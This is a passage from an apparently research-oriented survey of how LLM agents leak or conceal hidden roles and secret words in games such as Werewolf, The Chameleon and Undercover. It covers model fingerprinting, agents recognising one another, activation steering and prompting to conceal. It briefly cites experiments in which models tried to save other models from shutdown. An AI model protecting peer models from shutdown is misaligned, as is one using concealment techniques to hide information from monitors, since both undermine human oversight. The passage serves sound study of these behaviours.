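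Newer experiments with language models do find a trace in that situation. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two GPT-4.1 agents about a fictional incident, such as a stolen password. The prompts allowed one agent to lie and required the other to tell the truth. Both were told that the agent judged guilty would be shut off, so both had a reason to convince the visitors.

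The agent with permission to lie hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful agent. It also asked three times as many questions back and wrote slightly shorter answers. A simple classifier using hedges, question marks, ellipses and length identified it in 75.6% of 415 sessions, compared with 56.6% for the visitors. Always choosing the agent with fewer words per answer would have been right 60.8% of the time. Visitors who made a direct accusation did worse than those who didn't (51% against 60%), perhaps because they had already made up their minds.

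These figures show that a role can leave a strong trace in one model's wording, but they don't separate the effect of lying from other differences between the roles. The deceptive agent was also given a different story, in which it had committed the offence, and asking the detective a question may be a way to avoid a difficult subject. The classifier was trained and tested on the same three stories. The finding about length is also hard to reconcile with the werewolves who explained themselves too much, although the two studies measured different things.

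*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in *Among Us*, a game in which hidden impostors sabotage a crew, deceptive agents mostly kept giving task instructions instead of switching to denials or justifications. The paper describes their deception as an intensified form of ordinary communication. Deception also increased with the overall amount of talk, but this may be partly because agents who talk more make more statements of every kind.

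The newer results are compatible with the 2019 review, because a model can have a recognisable way of playing one role in one game without there being a general style of deception. Such habits may be easier to exploit in models than in people. Human liars differ from one another, but every copy of a model given the same werewolf prompt starts with the same tendencies, which an opponent can learn from many earlier games. This knowledge may not help much against a different model, since Cui and colleagues' classifiers performed near chance on other models' messages.

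## Recognising which model is speaking, and agents that copy one another

Cui and colleagues' judges became better at spotting werewolves after reading how the same model had written in other games. A player can use such examples only if it knows which model it is facing. In a game with several models, an agent may recognise models from its own developer and treat them differently. If it remembers earlier games, it may also recognise an opponent under a new name and carry over its reputation, for example as a good liar. If the organiser gives a role to one model more often than to others, recognising that model also gives a clue to its role.

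Suppose seven different models play Werewolf, and two of them are werewolves. If the organiser deals the roles at random, a villager should start by giving every other player a 33% chance of being a werewolf, whichever model it is. If one model is instead a werewolf in 60% of its games and the other models share the remaining werewolf roles equally, a villager who recognises that model should start by giving it a 65% chance.

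Dealing roles at random removes this clue, but recognising the model can still help. Let *R* be a player's role, *M* its model and *T* the transcript. If role and model are independent,

I(*R*; *T* | *M*) = I(*R*; *T*) + I(*R*; *M* | *T*)

The last term is never negative, so the transcript reveals at least as much about the role to a reader who knows the model as to one who doesn't. The model's name alone carries no information about the role, but a reader who knows it can tell which habits to look for. If one model writes "too" constantly in every role and another does so only as a werewolf, the word is a more useful clue to a reader who can tell the two models apart.

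### How a classifier tells models apart

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each model and tested it on another 1,000 from each. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They then retrained it on altered versions of the responses to find out which features it relied on.

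| What the classifier reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full response | 97.1% |
| Words in order, without punctuation or layout | 95.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Layout only, such as headings, lists and bold type | 73.1% |
| First token only | about 50% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Most of what identifies a model is its choice of words. A simple classifier that weighed only how often single words and word pairs occurred still identified the model with 85.5% accuracy. GPT-4o favoured "such as", "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on" and used common words such as "the" and "of" less often than the other models did.

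Some of these habits would seldom appear in a game. A model that begins answers to users' requests with "Certainly" is unlikely to begin an accusation that way. Other habits carry over between tasks. Classifiers trained to tell four open-weight models apart on one collection of prompts scored between 88% and 99% on other collections, where chance was 25%. Asking the same four models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%, and asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4%. Paraphrasing by another model also left most of the fingerprint intact.

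Models are harder to recognise from short messages. The classifier's accuracy kept rising until it had read about 256 tokens. Most of the Werewolf and Mafia messages described earlier are shorter than that, and a clue in The Chameleon is a single word, so a player would probably need several turns to recognise a model.

Training affects a model's fingerprint more than sampling settings do. Sun and colleagues' classifier did only slightly better than chance at separating outputs of one model under different sampling settings. It separated four sizes of Qwen2.5 with 59.8% accuracy, where chance is 25%. When the researchers trained two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the classifier's accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. When they trained two copies of one base model, each on a different model's responses, it separated the copies with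 98.9% accuracy. An organiser who trains one version of a model to play werewolves and another to play villagers may therefore give each role its own fingerprint.

### Whether agents recognise one another

A classifier trained on 10,000 examples of each model has a large advantage over a player who has just joined a game. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can infer a conversation partner's identity and characteristics without such training. They call this ability *interlocutor awareness*.

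Nine models from five families answered questions from six collections covering mathematics, code, news summaries, dialogue, politics and moral values. In the main evaluation, another model read one question and its answer, then chose the writer's family from GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral, or said it could not tell. The prompt listed features to examine, which for dialogue included hedging, politeness and sentence length.

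Models were best at identifying their own family, and many did so more than 90% of the time. The researchers interpret this as self-recognition, but a model that always named its own family would also identify every member of it. The GPT models seem to have done this. Their F1 score for identifying GPT on mathematics was 0.37, and a model that answered "GPT" every time would score about 0.36, since two of the nine writers were GPT models.

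In a check with the answer options in random order, GPT models scored 0.36 for their own family and no more than 0.07 for any other. This also indicates that the same-family advantage is partly a habit of answering with one's own name, which would give a player no useful information. Claude models, by contrast, scored 0.41 for Claude and 0.38 for GPT, so they must have told the two apart to some extent.

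Recognition also depended on what the reading model could have seen in training. Readers identified the writing model's family 33.8% of the time when the writer was released before the reader's knowledge cut-off, and 14.9% of the time when it was released later. Random guessing among the five families would be right 20% of the time. Exact versions were even harder to identify, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly naming the version of four other models in between 0% and 26% of cases.

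A new model may therefore be hard to name, but a player in a game only has to notice that two players write alike, or that one writes differently from the rest. A multiple-choice question about model families doesn't measure that ability.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether agents behave differently when they are told who their partner is. In one experiment, a model wrote explanations to help another model solve mathematics problems. Telling the explaining model the solver's name raised accuracy by up to 10% for the weaker solvers but made little difference for the strongest. In another, models answered questions for a judge, and in most pairings the judge preferred answers written by a model that had been told the judge's name. Telling a model its target's name did not reliably help it persuade the target to produce prohibited content.

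In all three experiments the researchers supplied the partner's name, so the results show only that agents can use a partner's identity once they have it. The experiments didn't test whether an agent will infer an identity from style and then act on it, as a Werewolf player would have to.

### Political analysis with the names removed

Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, studied agents that all follow the same instructions, a setup closer to a game. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each analysed 55 political statements five times, with model names removed. Analyses by a Qwen and a Llama model formed a fifth class, labelled "unknown". A small classifier trained on these texts reached an F1 score of 0.978 on 24 statements it had not seen.

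With only about 440 training texts across the five classes, the classifier scored 0.977 on unseen statements. Cui and colleagues' 150 Werewolf games produced about 450 messages per model, so an opponent with access to old games could collect enough training text, although those messages were short and varied with the speaker's role.

Some signs are easy to see. Dietrich reports from earlier work on the same system that GPT-5.2 used the phrase "not verifiable as stated" in nearly all its analyses, and that Gemini models might mention having been trained by Google. Removing the model's name from the prompt doesn't remove these signs, because they are in the response. A filter for company names would catch the mention of Google but not GPT-5.2's phrase.

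Language models varied greatly in how well they could identify the writer of a text. Without examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right for 70.4% of the texts, choosing from four possible answers (25% by chance). With 40 labelled examples, it reached 99.6%. Llama 3.3 70B was near chance without examples and improved to only 38.7% or 47.3% with them (the paper gives both figures). Even if one agent can't recognise the others, a different agent may still be able to.

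Dietrich suggests that Claude partly recognised its own writing. It identified 79% of its own texts, compared with 62% of GPT's and 44% of Mistral's. But it also identified 97% of Gemini's, so self-recognition cannot be the main explanation for these results.

The concern behind the study is that models may protect other models they recognise. Dietrich cites experiments in which models tried to save others from being shut down. In Werewolf, the equivalent would be reluctance to vote out a player from the same model family. The study measured only recognition, so it provides no evidence that agents vote this way.

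### What removing the labels changes

Even without stylistic clues, a label on a message can affect how an agent treats it. In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The prompt normally labels each earlier answer as the agent's own or a peer's. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed these labels and measured the effect in *When Identity Skews Debate*.

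They looked at cases where an agent and its peer disagreed. *Conformity* is how often the agent then switched to the peer's answer, and *obstinacy* is how often it kept its own. In their mathematical model,

conformity − obstinacy = [(*b*_peer − *b*_self) + (*w*_peer − *w*_self)] / *B*

Here *b* is the agent's prior belief in each answer, *w* is the extra weight it gives an answer because of the label, and *B* is the sum of its belief weights over all possible answers. Without labels, the two *w* terms should be equal. Among copies of one model, the two *b* terms should also cancel on average, so the gap should be about zero.

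On medical questions, copies of Qwen2.5 32B switched to the peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept their own in 19%, a gap of 0.608. Without labels showing which answer was the peer's, they switched in 51% and kept their own in 49%, a gap of 0.024. The agents had been deferring to the word "peer" more than to the argument. Removing the labels also made them 64% less likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong one, but 15% less likely to correct a wrong answer. Across five models and four sets of questions, removing the labels made agents less inclined to follow the peer in 18 of the 20 combinations.

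The gap did not always disappear. On the medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B went from favouring the peer by 0.151 to favouring itself by 0.157. Since the agents were copies of one model, their wording is unlikely to have shown which answer was whose. Sampling noise or the order of the answers in the prompt is a more likely cause.

The method deletes labels but leaves the text of each answer unchanged, so a phrase such as "not verifiable as stated" would remain. One can infer from this that the method fails to hide different models from one another. Choi, Zhu and Li report similar effects of labels when different models debate, but their main experiments used copies of one model, where style gives no clue to identity. The near-zero gaps therefore don't show that anonymity would hold between models that write differently.

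A game can't remove labels altogether, because players need to know who accused whom. The organiser can only replace informative names with uninformative ones.

### Agents that grow more alike

In the fingerprint studies, each model wrote on its own, but players in a game read one another's messages. People in conversation tend to become more alike in wording, and linguists have documented this at many levels of language. The same tendency, called *convergence*, appears in language models.

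Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, instructed 17 GPT-4o agents to speak in different ways. They paired every agent with every other to discuss what makes a good day, which gave 124 usable conversations. They used software to break each sentence into grammatical structures. They then checked whether the structures in the second half of a conversation had been used by the partner in the first half, and compared this with the first half of an unrelated conversation.

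Grammatical structures were more likely to have come up earlier in the same conversation. For a structure of average frequency, the odds were about 22% higher, compared with 26% in a collection of human telephone calls. Over 506 conversations between one pair of agents, their grammar grew steadily more similar, with the largest change near the start.

The agents may have drifted back from their assigned styles towards GPT-4o's usual one. Drift can't explain the first result, because it would make unrelated conversations more alike too. The second analysis doesn't include a comparison with unrelated conversations, so drift could explain part of its result. Both analyses used one model, one topic and one language, English.

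A model can also adapt after reading a single sentence. Kandra and colleagues cite an experiment by Cai and colleagues (2024), in which ChatGPT and Vicuna tended to reuse the construction of the sentence they had just read. After "gave the child a book", for instance, a model becomes more likely to write "showed the guest a room" than "showed a room to the guest". These studies measured grammar, but Sun and colleagues found most of the fingerprint in vocabulary, so two agents could come to share sentence patterns and still be easy to tell apart by their words.

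In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) describe a more extreme form of copying, in which an agent abandons its own role and takes on its partner's, as when a customer begins to speak for the hotel. They had customer agents negotiate with seller agents over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. GPT-4o then marked cases of echoing in the finished conversations, and agreed with human readers on 91% of a sample of 150.

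Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% across models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rates, while GPT-5 stayed at or below about 10% in each of the three markets. Reasoning made little difference: reasoning versions averaged 32.8% and the others 37.7%. Explicitly instructing the agent to represent only the customer's interests did not eliminate echoing. In medical consultations, where doctor and patient have clearly different roles, most models did not echo at all.

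On average, echoing began between the seventh and eighth turns. Players in Cui and colleagues' Werewolf games averaged about three messages each, so many games may end too soon for echoing to develop. But a Werewolf player also reads messages from up to 11 others, and nobody has tested whether reading messages from so many players makes echoing start sooner.

Requiring each response to begin with a statement of the agent's role reduced echoing to about 9%. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested this only with GPT and Claude models, so the figure shouldn't be compared with Gemini's 70%. In a hidden-role game, the statement would have to stay private. They put the statement in a separate field and passed only the message to the other agent, and a game engine could do the same.

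### Whether copying hides a secret or exposes it

If players converge, differences between models and between roles should shrink as the game goes on, making both harder to identify. None of these experiments tested this by comparing a guesser's performance on early and late messages. In Cui and colleagues' games, the roles' use of intensified language grew further apart over time, so an organiser should not rely on convergence to hide players' roles.

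Echoing could hide a role almost completely. A werewolf that echoed the villagers would begin to hunt werewolves in earnest, and its wording might then be hard to distinguish from a villager's. But it would also be working against its own side, and anyone who measured only leakage would mistake this failure for good concealment.

Copying may have the opposite effect on a player who lacks the secret. A chameleon has to build its clue from what others have said, while an informed player can add something new. Suppose informed players repeat an earlier idea in 40% of their clues and the chameleon does so in 80%. In a four-player game, an informed player starts by giving each of the other three a 33% chance of being the chameleon. If one of them repeats an idea, that player's chance rises to 50%. If the chameleon's other 20% of clues contain new ideas that fit the secret, a clue of that kind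 lowers the chance to 14%.

These figures are invented, and the effect is an inference that none of these studies tested. Some evidence points the other way. In He and colleagues' games, undercover players were safer in the first round if they described the majority's word. But these players had worked out the word and could describe it in their own way. A player who repeats phrases without understanding them may be less safe.

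An organiser can check this in recorded games by scoring how closely each message resembles the earlier ones, then comparing the scores of players with and without the secret. The players compared should have spoken at the same point in the round, because later speakers have more messages to copy.

### Assigning models, names, seats and roles

The simplest protection against fingerprints is to use one model for all seats. Every agent should have the same model version, provider and any extra training, and the same private prompt except for the secret. Agents will still show signs of their role, and these may even be easier to read, since an agent might predict how a copy of itself would talk as a werewolf. The results also apply only to that model.

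In games that compare different models, the organiser can give players random names that reveal neither model nor role, keep them fixed during a game and draw new ones for the next. An agent that remembers past games can still recognise an old opponent by its style. Unless the experiment is about reputation, the organiser can start every agent with an empty memory so that reputations don't carry over between games.

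Each player's model, place in the speaking order and role should be drawn at random, independently of the other two. The first clue in The Chameleon reveals the most, so a model that always spoke first would seem more prone to giving away information than it is.

A perfectly balanced schedule can reveal roles if agents remember earlier games. For example, with seven models and two werewolves per game, a schedule could make each model a werewolf exactly twice in seven games. An agent that recognised the models and had learned the roles in the first six games could then work out both werewolves in the seventh. Drawing roles independently at random for each game avoids this, but some models may then be werewolves slightly more often than others.

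A study that would otherwise give each team its own model can mix the models within both teams, so that a player's model no longer reveals its role. The organiser can still estimate each model's contribution from many games. To test whether recognition affected results from single-model teams, the organiser can run games with single-model teams and games with mixed teams, using the same two models and having each play each side equally often in the single-model games. If villagers find werewolves more often when all the werewolves use the other model, they may be recognising the model rather than detecting lies. A classifier trained to identify the model from the public messages would show whether the players could have recognised it.

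## Telling agents to conceal, and steering them to do so

The easiest constraint to add is an instruction in the agent's private prompt, which works with any model and needs no change to the game engine. Published games already use such instructions, but most of them leave the difficult judgement to the agent.

In *MAgÏC*, one prompt for Chameleon players who know the secret word includes the reminder "don't reveal the secret code". Read literally, this forbids only naming the word, so a player whose word is "Burger King" can say "Whopper" and still comply. The same prompt encourages the player to cast suspicion on someone by giving a more specific clue than that person's, which usually reveals more. A chameleon who speaks first is told to "try to be general in case you expose yourself". In Undercover, players who are unsure who is undercover are told to "give a not-too-specific clue", but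 the prompt doesn't define "too specific". All these sentences belong to larger sets of instructions, so their separate effects are unknown.

The prompt in *SNEAK* is stricter and also bans initials, spelling hints, translations and direct synonyms. Software could check for most of these. But the prompt still allows associations, which is how "fetch" gives away "dog".

The equivalent instruction for an agent with a hidden role is to talk like a villager or to avoid suspicion. In Cui and colleagues' experiment with a fixed public context, werewolves given either instruction still used more words expressing certainty than villagers did.

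An instruction to hide something may backfire. In one condition of *Can You Keep a Secret?*, models had to actively hide a secret word while writing an unrelated text. The paper links the results to *ironic rebound*, in which trying to suppress a thought makes it more prominent. Words in a prompt can influence unrelated text, so an organiser could reduce this risk by stating the secret once and not repeating it in the rule about hiding it, though nobody has tested this in a game.

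The instruction should also cover every phase of play, because some models tested by He and colleagues kept the secret word out of their clues but then named it in the discussion.

### Ten levels of concealment

Karabag and colleagues tested whether a more precise instruction would help. Just before an informed player gave its clue, they added a sentence telling it how much to reveal, from level 1 (most cryptic) to level 10 (most revealing). They then compared games at level 1 with ordinary games, using Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B. The table also shows games with the temperature raised from 0 to 1 and games with steering, explained below. Each row covers about 100 games against a chameleon of the same model and about 100 against GPT-5.

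| Informed players | Catch the chameleon | Caught chameleon names the word | Win | Caught GPT-5 names the word | Win against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 44% | 86% | 6% | 82% | 5% |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 33% | 88% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama, told level 1 | 22% | 68% | 7% | 84% | 3% |
| Llama, steered | 21% | 48% | 11% | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3, ordinary | 38% | 71% | 11% | 91% | 2% |
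| Qwen3, temperature 1 | 36% | 71% | 10% | 84% | 4% |
| Qwen3, told level 1 | 40% | 68% | 13% | 91% | 2% |
| Qwen3, steered | 41% | 56% | 18% | 88% | 3% |

Even the most extreme instruction barely changed the win rates, and with Qwen3 it hardly changed anything else. Llama's players became more cryptic, and a caught Llama chameleon named the word less often (68% of the time instead of 86%). But the players also caught the chameleon only half as often, about as often as random voting would, so the two effects cancelled out. Against GPT-5, the players voted less accurately and hid the word no better.

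Karabag and colleagues suggest that the models underestimate how much others can infer. When a Llama player was given no target level, its internal values resembled those of a player told to aim for about level 6. They interpret this to mean that the model tries to balance revealing and concealing, but its clue gives away far more than intended.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. Level 6 is a point on a scale defined by the model's own responses to instructions and doesn't measure what the model expects an opponent to work out. A simpler possibility is that the players had to answer with a single word and had no chance to compare it with the other words on the list. The result also comes from two open-weight models and one wording of the instruction, so a newer model might follow the instruction better.

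### Steering the model's internal values

Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*, which later layers use to predict the next token. *Activation steering* changes these numbers directly while the model writes. If instructions to be cryptic and instructions to be revealing shift the hidden state in opposite directions, adding a larger shift in the cryptic direction might make the model conceal more than any instruction does.

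Karabag and colleagues first checked that such a direction exists. They recorded hidden states from 700 games with instructed levels, just before a player gave its clue. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. Along the main direction, the states lined up in order of the instructed level. The instruction therefore affected the model internally, even though it had little effect on the results.

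To build the steering vector, they needed only four games from one category. They ran each game at level 3 and at level 9, recorded the hidden states at layer 40, and averaged them for each level. If *m*₃ and *m*₉ are the two averages, *h* is the hidden state in a new game and *c* is the chosen strength, the steered state is

*h*′ = *h* + *c* (*m*₃ − *m*₉) / ‖*m*₃ − *m*₉‖

The division gives the direction a length of 1, so *c* alone sets the size of the change. The players received no instructed level in these games. For Llama, the strength was 16, although 6 would cover the whole range that the ten instructions produced. Steering therefore pushed the model well beyond anything it did when told to be cryptic.

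After steering, caught chameleons named the word in 48% of cases with Llama, down from 86%, and in 56% with Qwen3, down from 71%. The players' win rates rose from 6% to 11% with Llama and from 11% to 18% with Qwen3. Both are still below the 23% they could achieve by saying nothing informative. Against GPT-5, the steered players won only 7% and 3% of games, respectively.

These figures come from small samples. Llama's 48% is based on about 21 caught chameleons. The fall from 86% is unlikely to be chance, but the difference from the 68% achieved by instruction alone could be, as could either increase in win rate.

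Steering made Llama's clues more general. For "scarf", on a list of clothes, unsteered players said "Neck", "Wool" and "Knit", while steered players said "Fabric", "Texture" and "Pattern", which fit almost everything on the list. On a list of inventions, the steered clues were "Signal", "Wave" and "Flicker" for "TV", and "Wave", "Signal" and "Vibration" for "radio". These clues barely distinguish the two words, so an opponent can hardly tell which is meant, but neither can an ally who is checking whether the speaker knows the right one. This fits Llama's 21% success in catching the chameleon, no better than random voting. Qwen3's players caught the chameleon as often as before, so steering may have helped them conceal the word without making it harder for allies to check each other.

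Steering requires access to the model's internal values, so an organiser cannot steer models that are available only through a provider's interface. It also changes the model under test, so the results no longer show how the released version plays. Steering only one side can create a new leak. Karabag and colleagues steered only the informed players, so a chameleon's ordinary, specific clue could stand out among their vague ones. Steering every player would avoid this difference, but they did not test it.

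### More thinking before speaking

GPT-5 reasoned before giving its clues in the Chameleon experiments and still lost every game to a GPT-5 chameleon, so answering too quickly may not be the only reason agents reveal secrets. *SNEAK* tests more directly whether reasoning helps, by comparing three methods with a direct answer. In step-by-step reasoning, the model writes a short argument before its message. In self-checking, it writes several candidate messages, checks and corrects them, and chooses one. In two-step refinement, it writes a message from the secret and then a second message based on the first. In an invented example where the secret is "turkey", the first message might be "Thanksgiving" and the second "November".

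| Model and method | Usefulness | Leakage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 63.5% | 49.9% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 84.1% | 67.8% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.4, self-checking | 87.0% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4, refinement | 84.6% | 68.2% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3 235B, direct | 90.8% | 67.8% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 92.0% | 67.2% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3 235B, self-checking | 91.9% | 69.8% | 24.5% |
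| Qwen3 235B, refinement | 77.1% | 47.0% | 33.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B, direct | 92.2% | 59.2% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, reasoning | 83.4% | 47.9% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, self-checking | 92.0% | 59.9% | 34.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refinement | 63.3% | 26.4% | 40.8% |

Refinement was the only method that raised any model's score by more than five points. It raised Qwen3's score from 25.6% to 33.6%. The probability the opponent assigned to the secret word fell from roughly 70% to 51%, but the probability the ally assigned to the real message also fell, from about 92% to 81%. For Gemma, leakage fell by 33 points and usefulness by 29, so the score rose by only 6.

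The effect of refinement also depends on which model plays the allies. Refinement raised Gemma's score by more than ten points when Llama or Qwen played the readers, but lowered it from 39.4% to 33.2% when Mixtral did, because usefulness dropped from 84% to 48%. A hint based on another hint works only if the ally can follow both steps, so an organiser should test refinement with the models that will play.

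None of the methods changed GPT-5.4's score much. Usefulness and leakage both seem to rise sharply compared with its direct answers, but in the test with new decoys, its direct answers showed 69% leakage, about the same as with all three methods. The extra steps may therefore have had almost no effect on what it revealed.

Self-checking did little for any model, perhaps because the checker had already been given the secret and could not easily judge the message as an outsider would. The main prompt also instructed the model to think about what "uniquely characterizes" the secret word, so more careful thought can lead to a more revealing clue. Instructing the model to consider how many other words on the list fit the message would better test whether reasoning improves concealment.

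### Choosing a tone

Some agents choose their tone in a separate step. *Revac* (Arya, Anish and Ranjan, 2026) describes a Mafia-playing agent that won one division of the MindGames Arena competition. One model call writes a private analysis of the game, using a memory of each player's claims and who has accused or defended whom. A tone selector then picks a style, and another call writes the public message.

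The tones include aggressive, withdrawn, firmly logical and sceptical. An aggressive message might demand that a silent player reveal its role. In one example, a mafia member under suspicion adopts a confused tone to sound like a panicked innocent player, writing, "I'm just a normal villager guys, no special powers."

Arya and colleagues call the selector invaluable, but they did not isolate its effect. The competition result, a skill rating of 13.9 against 7.8 for the runner-up, reflects the whole agent. They also compared versions with and without the selector on 13 prepared game situations. With the selector, the combined score rose from 0.66 to 0.80 for GPT-5-mini but fell slightly for GPT-5 and Kimi K2. That test measured only how well the agent identified roles and explained its reasoning, not whether tone made the messages more persuasive or harder to read. To find out, the organiser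 would have to run the same agent with the selector switched off, or with tones chosen at random, and give the messages to a guesser.

A selector knows the agent's role, so its choice of tones could add a leak. If it chose the confused tone for 30% of mafia messages and 10% of villagers' messages, each confused message would triple the odds that its author is mafia. The example message carries a similar risk, since human readers in Cui and colleagues' study found that werewolves presented themselves as fair or reliable more than villagers did. An organiser can easily check for this by recording the selected tones and testing whether they alone predict the role.

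### What else a style instruction changes

A tone or style instruction can alter qualities that it doesn't mention. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured these side effects for 12 common styles, including concise, polite, impartial and expert. GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B answered opening messages from everyday and task-related conversations, with and without an instruction to adopt one of the styles. Qwen3-8B then judged which reply showed each of the 12 qualities more strongly. If an instruction has no effect on a quality, the styled reply should win half the comparisons.

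Replies written under the instruction to be concise won only 25.6% of the comparisons for expertise and 23.2% for helpfulness. Asking for efficiency made replies seem less expert, even though asking for expertise made them seem more efficient. Asking for an engaging or outgoing style also tended to make replies longer, so an instruction about personality can change length, which is easy to measure.

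The obvious fix is to ask for both qualities. When Cho and colleagues asked Llama to be concise and expert, its win rate for expertise rose from 28% to 71%, but its win rate for concision fell from 81% to 48%, so it was no longer more concise than an uninstructed reply. Steering Llama towards expertise had a similar result, with win rates of 66% for expertise and 37% for concision. Some qualities combined well. Asking Qwen3 to be efficient as well as polite made it seem more polite and more efficient than asking for politeness alone.

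These experiments used single short replies, fairly small models and another model as the judge, so the percentages may not carry over to a game. A judge model that rates longer replies as more expert could also exaggerate the effect of concision. But the audience in a game is often other language models, so their judgments matter even if a person would disagree. A seer told to be concise might therefore seem less knowledgeable to the villagers it needs to convince.

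A style instruction given to only one role is even riskier, because opponents can use each side effect to recognise that role. Giving every player the same instruction removes this difference between the prompts, but a werewolf and a villager may still respond to it differently, so the organiser has to compare the roles on qualities the instruction didn't mention.

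## Limits on length, vocabulary and message format

An agent told to conceal something has to judge how much each message reveals. Software can enforce a limit on the form of a message without relying on that judgement, by counting characters, searching for a banned word or rejecting anything that isn't on a list. The limits below run roughly from loosest to strictest. Researchers have used all of them in games, but have rarely run the same game with and without one, so most evidence about their effects is indirect.

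### Character and sentence limits

The Chinese Werewolf platform in Cui and colleagues' study cuts every speech off at 240 characters. This gives readers fewer words to use as evidence and hides how far a speech ran over the limit. It doesn't affect word choice, and language models could still guess a speaker's role from a single message with 61% to 70% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Roles therefore leak despite the cap, but the study has no uncapped games for comparison, so it can't show whether the cap reduces the leak.

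Of the 5,404 messages, 1,199 had at least 235 characters, so the platform may have cut off as many as 22% of them. If one model is wordier than the others, more of its speeches will break off in mid-sentence, which readers can easily notice and use to recognise it. Cut-off speeches could also reveal roles. Human readers found that werewolves explained themselves too much, so werewolves may reach the limit more often than villagers, though the study does not report truncation by role. If 30% of werewolves' speeches and 20% of villagers' broke off, each broken speech would multiply the odds that its author is a werewolf by 1.5. An organiser can avoid this by having the engine privately request a shorter version of any speech that exceeds the limit.

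Makery's *Japanese chatbots impersonate werewolves* (2017) describes a contest for Werewolf programs that banned punctuation and emoticons and gave each program five seconds to respond. Such a ban prevents leaks through those features, but vocabulary reveals more. Sun and colleagues' classifier still identified the model 95% of the time from text without punctuation or layout.

Undercover experiments often allow only one sentence per turn. *Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in CK-Arena, a version of the game with four majority and two undercover players. A single sentence leaves little room for needless justification or elaborate layout, but it can still reveal the concept. The CK-Arena prompt rates five sample descriptions of a soccer ball for detail, from 0.2 for "A spherical object" to 1 for a mention of athletes kicking and heading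 it on a green field, and both fit in one sentence. The prompt asks for a "brief" sentence but doesn't define "brief", so sentence length can still distinguish one model from another.

### From ten words to one

*Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* tests models under a tighter limit. Models first described a word in up to 100 words so that someone could easily guess it. They then described it in up to 10 words so that nobody could, after listing similar words and looking for what those words had in common. Human raters scored how accurately each description matched the target word and some alternatives, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate).

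| Model | 100 words: target | 100 words: alternatives | 10 words: target | 10 words: alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.87 | 2.08 | 2.85 | 2.83 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4.82 | 2.14 | 3.46 | 2.44 |
| Vicuna 7B | 4.79 | 2.15 | 3.83 | 2.15 |

Under a ten-word limit, human raters found that GPT-4's descriptions fitted the target no better than the alternatives, so the descriptions hid it well. Vicuna's descriptions still pointed clearly to the target under the same limit, so ten words can be enough to give a secret away, depending on how the model uses them. The test can't isolate the effect of length, because the instructions changed along with the limit. The result also depends on who reads the descriptions. GPT-4 rated its own short descriptions 4.38 for the target and 3.06 for the alternatives, a gap that human raters did not see.

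Secrets also leaked under the five-word limit in *SNEAK* and through the one-word clues in Karabag and colleagues' games of The Chameleon. A one-word limit removes nearly all stylistic leaks, including hedging, sentence length and function words, and the engine can remove capital letters too, but the clue's content still leaks information. The limit also makes mistakes more serious, because an informed player whose clue is too vague can't add a second hint and may look like the chameleon.

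Wei, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Word Games*, added a word limit to a prompt for the game Undercover to stop players revealing too much. The majority won 81 of 100 games with the new description prompt and 72 without it. The prompt also changed what players described in each round, so the limit may not have caused the improvement, and a difference of nine games could be due to chance.

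### No repeated descriptions

Many versions of Undercover forbid players to repeat an earlier description. This stops a player who doesn't know the majority's word from copying someone who does. A paraphrase can pass a check for exact repeats, so CK-Arena has language models score each statement's novelty. For example, "a ball kicked on grass" scores 0.4 out of 1 if it follows "a ball used on a green field".

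The rule creates a new leak because players run out of descriptions that fit both words. Suppose two similar words share ten features and there are six players. The first round uses six features, and the fourth speaker in the second round uses the last one. Every later speaker has to mention something that fits only their own word, which exposes an undercover player or, if the speaker is in the majority, gives away the majority's word.

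This may have happened in a CK-Arena game with the words "marker" and "crayon". After two rounds, the last undercover player, GPT-5, said that its object's tip "tends to get blunt with use", and the others voted it out. Xu and colleagues suggest that there may have been no shared features left to mention, or that GPT-5 may not have worked out the majority's word.

In later rounds, Wei and colleagues told players to describe attributes that nobody had mentioned. In one game, a player held "lion" while the other three held "bear". Its descriptions grew from two sentences to four and then six, despite the word limit. It had also hinted at its word in the first round by mentioning a mane. Randomizing the speaking order each round would spread the disadvantage of speaking late more evenly, but players would still run out of safe descriptions.

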